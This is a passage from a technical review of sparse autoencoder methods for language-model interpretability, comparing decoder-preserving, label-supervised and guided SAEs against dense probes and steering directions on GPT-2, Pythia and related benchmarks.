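This only partly solves the problem of rare, weak targets. In a simplified case without sparsity, Deshpande shows that omitting a direction adds (s / (s + λ))² to the distortion, where s is the direction's mean squared size over all tokens. In the earlier example, s was 7.5 for the common topic and 0.08 for the rare target. With λ = 0.01, the added distortions are 0.997 and 0.79, so the target matters almost as much as the topic. With λ = 1, they are 0.78 and 0.005, so the target matters even less relative to the topic than it did before. Omitting a direction with a larger s always adds more distortion, so random targets cannot make a weak direction matter more than a strong one in this case.

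Giving chosen targets more weight during training can change the order. Deshpande gave extra weight to a group of weak features in synthetic data. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered the median distortion for new targets built from those features by 25.3%, without reducing reconstruction quality.

On GPT-2 small, he used only random targets. He trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs, one in each pair with the new term and one without, using 16,384 latents and 100 million tokens for each SAE. The term reduced distortion on new text by 10.6–11.4%, and reconstruction error fell very slightly. He had chosen the term's weight in advance as the smallest one tested that cut distortion by at least 10% without raising the error by more than 1%. A weight eight times as large cut distortion by about 24% but raised the error by about 7%.

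The new SAEs did not do better in every use. When Deshpande replaced GPT-2's activations with the reconstructions, accuracy on name completion was 0.9–2.4 points lower with the new SAEs than with ordinary ones. A probe can adapt to the reconstructions because the user retrains it, but the model's later layers stay fixed. In a single pair of SAEs on Pythia-160M, probes on five latents also had an AUC 0.004 lower with the new term. The method preserves information in the reconstruction as a whole and does not concentrate it in a few latents. It could plausibly recover the AUC that DeepMind's probe lost on reconstructions of harmful requests, but Deshpande did not test this.

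### Labels, new targets and shortcuts

The methods differ in what they need and in how much work a new target takes.

| Approach | Labels | Work for a new target |
|---|---|---|
| Selection from a finished SAE | Needed by most rules | Rank the same latents again |
| Supervised dictionary (Makelov and colleagues) | Every relevant variable for each prompt | Compute new averages |
| ClasSAE (Stępień and colleagues) | A class for each training example | Train again with new labels |
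| Reserved latents (Yang and colleagues, Härle and colleagues) | The target for each example or token | Add a latent and train further |
| Decoder-preserving SAE (Deshpande) | None with random targets | Select latents or train a probe |

An SAE trained without labels takes a lot of compute to make but can serve many users with different targets. Training with labels gives up some of this advantage. Härle and colleagues showed that a user can instead add labels to a finished SAE. For personal data, the best latent's average accuracy was 76% with this approach and 64% when they used labels from the start, but adding them afterwards made the reconstruction error four times as high. ClasSAE also loses reconstruction quality. Its soft variant left 6.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.7% for BatchTopK. With shuffled labels it left only 2.3%, so the loss came from fitting real classes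 and not from the method's added components. Training took about an hour instead of under ten minutes.

Training with labels can also build a spurious correlation into a latent. In the biased biographies used to test SHIFT, gender predicted profession perfectly, so a latent reserved for professors could lower its classification loss just as well by detecting men. SHIFT works by ablating separate latents for gender, so it could not repair a single latent that mixes gender with profession. AlignSAE's penalty on correlations might make this worse, because a free latent for gender would correlate strongly with the reserved latents in such data, and the penalty would make the SAE less likely to learn one. No one has run these methods on the biased biographies, so the size of this risk is unknown.

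### Comparisons with dense directions

Someone with enough labels to train an SAE this way could also train a dense probe, and none of the studies above shows that a supervised latent detects its target better than such a probe. Stępień and colleagues compared ClasSAE only with other SAEs and did not report a classifier trained on the raw CLIP embeddings. On two-step questions, Yang and colleagues' dense probe and reserved latents both identified the kind of fact with about 100% accuracy.

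The evidence is somewhat better for control. On the two-step questions, steering with a reserved latent changed the answer correctly more often than steering with the probe's weights, though both mostly failed. Härle and colleagues compared their Guided SAE with a steering direction computed from labelled examples, the same kind of baseline as DiffMean. Their success score averages two ratings, one for the desired property and one for language quality.

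| Method | Less toxicity | Shakespearean style | Both | Less personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Direction from labelled examples | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Guided SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The Guided SAE matched or beat the dense direction on every task, and its lead was largest on personal data. The ordinary SAE also beat the dense direction there, so training with labels accounts for only about half of that lead.
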